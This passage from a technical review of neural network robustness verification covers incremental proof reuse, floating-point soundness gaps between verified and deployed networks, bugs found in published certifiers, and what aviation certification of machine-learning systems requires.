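The gains vary even when the network hasn't been updated. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, tested templates on many related problems for the same network, where an attacker may change a few pixels arbitrarily. With templates at two fixed layers, verification ran at between 0.86 and 1.91 times its normal speed in one set of tests. Networks trained to be certifiable gained the most. Several others became slower to verify, because few problems fitted inside a template and the checks took time. Using a short trial run to choose the layers, or to drop the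 templates, made verification 1.13 times as fast on average as the fixed choice. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also reuses work on an unchanged network, by recording combinations of ReLU states that can't occur. It achieves speed-ups of up to 1.9 times.

*Sparse Transfer Learning Accelerates and Enhances Certified Robustness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes an update easier to verify by changing only a few weights. The method stores each layer's output for the noisy copies that smoothing needs, then calculates only the contribution of the changed weights. Changing 8% of the weights, in whole channels, cut verification time on CIFAR-10 by 72.8%. With additional training measures, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was 60.6%, compared with 62.2% when all weights could change.

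The calculation they describe seems to omit the effect of changes in a layer's input. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, so an input of 1 gives stored outputs of 2 and 6. If an update changes the first weight to 2.1, the correct final output is 6.3. The second weight hasn't changed, so adding only the contribution of changed weights leaves the final output at 6. An exact method also has to pass the changed input through the old weights, which takes more computation. Without that step, the votes don't come from the updated network, and the smoothing proof doesn't apply to it.

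All the methods that reuse stored results for particular images speed up verification only on the old test set, because newly collected images have no stored proofs. When an operator retrains a network because of drift, they still have to certify the new images from scratch.

### The verified network and the one that runs

Most verifiers assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. Evaluated from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

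In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks to behave differently depending on how a computer runs them. One classified 0.11% of MNIST test images correctly when a graphics card processed them one at a time, and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. The verifiers they tested, which included versions of β-CROWN, detected this network's hidden behaviour. None detected the hidden behaviour of another network, which depended on whether the computer used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

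Somebody has to build such a network on purpose. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and threaten only proofs with almost no margin. The 2τ rule applies here too. If rounding can change each score by at most 0.001, a proven margin above 0.002 is safe. That limit must hold for every order of operations the hardware might use, but finding the worst order may be computationally intractable. Szász and colleagues show that bound propagation is sound for a deployed network if the hardware always uses the same order of operations and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. A new chip, library or batch size then requires a new proof.

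Floating-point rounding can also invalidate the certificates from randomized smoothing. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed a classifier with a certified radius of 1.26 around a point, even though its prediction changed at a distance of about 0.8. The classifier detected traces of the original pixel value that rounding leaves in the noisy copies. They also give a corrected procedure that adds almost no overhead for images. On the ordinary image classifiers they tested, it produced nearly the same certificates as the usual procedure.

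Verification software can also contain mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found errors in a published certifier based on Lipschitz bounds. After they rescaled a network's weights, the certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on the 10,000 MNIST test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified. They then wrote their own certifier, which calculates with exact fractions, and proved its code correct with a program verifier, although some floating-point issues remain.

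Such errors are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer for most test problems. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) generate networks that are robust by construction. In one type, the early layers map every image within the budget to the same point, so the later layers can't change the prediction, however complicated they are. Using these problems, they found several faults in how popular verifiers handle numerical tolerances, and an implementation bug.

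A simpler test is to attack the deployed software on its actual hardware, using perturbations within the certified radius. A single successful attack disproves a deterministic certificate for that deployment.

### Data and labels in aircraft certification

Regulators may want to know more than the proofs establish, as they do in aviation. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) summarise the European rules at the time as requiring aircraft systems to perform their intended function safely under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. They expected this requirement to stay the same for machine learning, but found that the technical standards gave too little guidance on how to show that a system meets it.

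For a network that detects runways, nobody can write down every combination of weather, light and sensor error, so the training images partly take the place of a written specification. The developer has to describe the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data represent them and are correctly labeled. Robustness to small changes is only part of what the developer has to show.

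Test data are weaker evidence if the developer already knows them. In 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Voráček and Hein expected authorities to check certified robustness under it. They warned that a dishonest company could produce false certificates for a known or leaked test set. False certificates are much harder to produce for a fresh sample that the company hasn't seen.

Vidot and colleagues consider only networks that finish training before installation. Their process does not cover networks that update their normalisation statistics in flight or retrain on their own labels.
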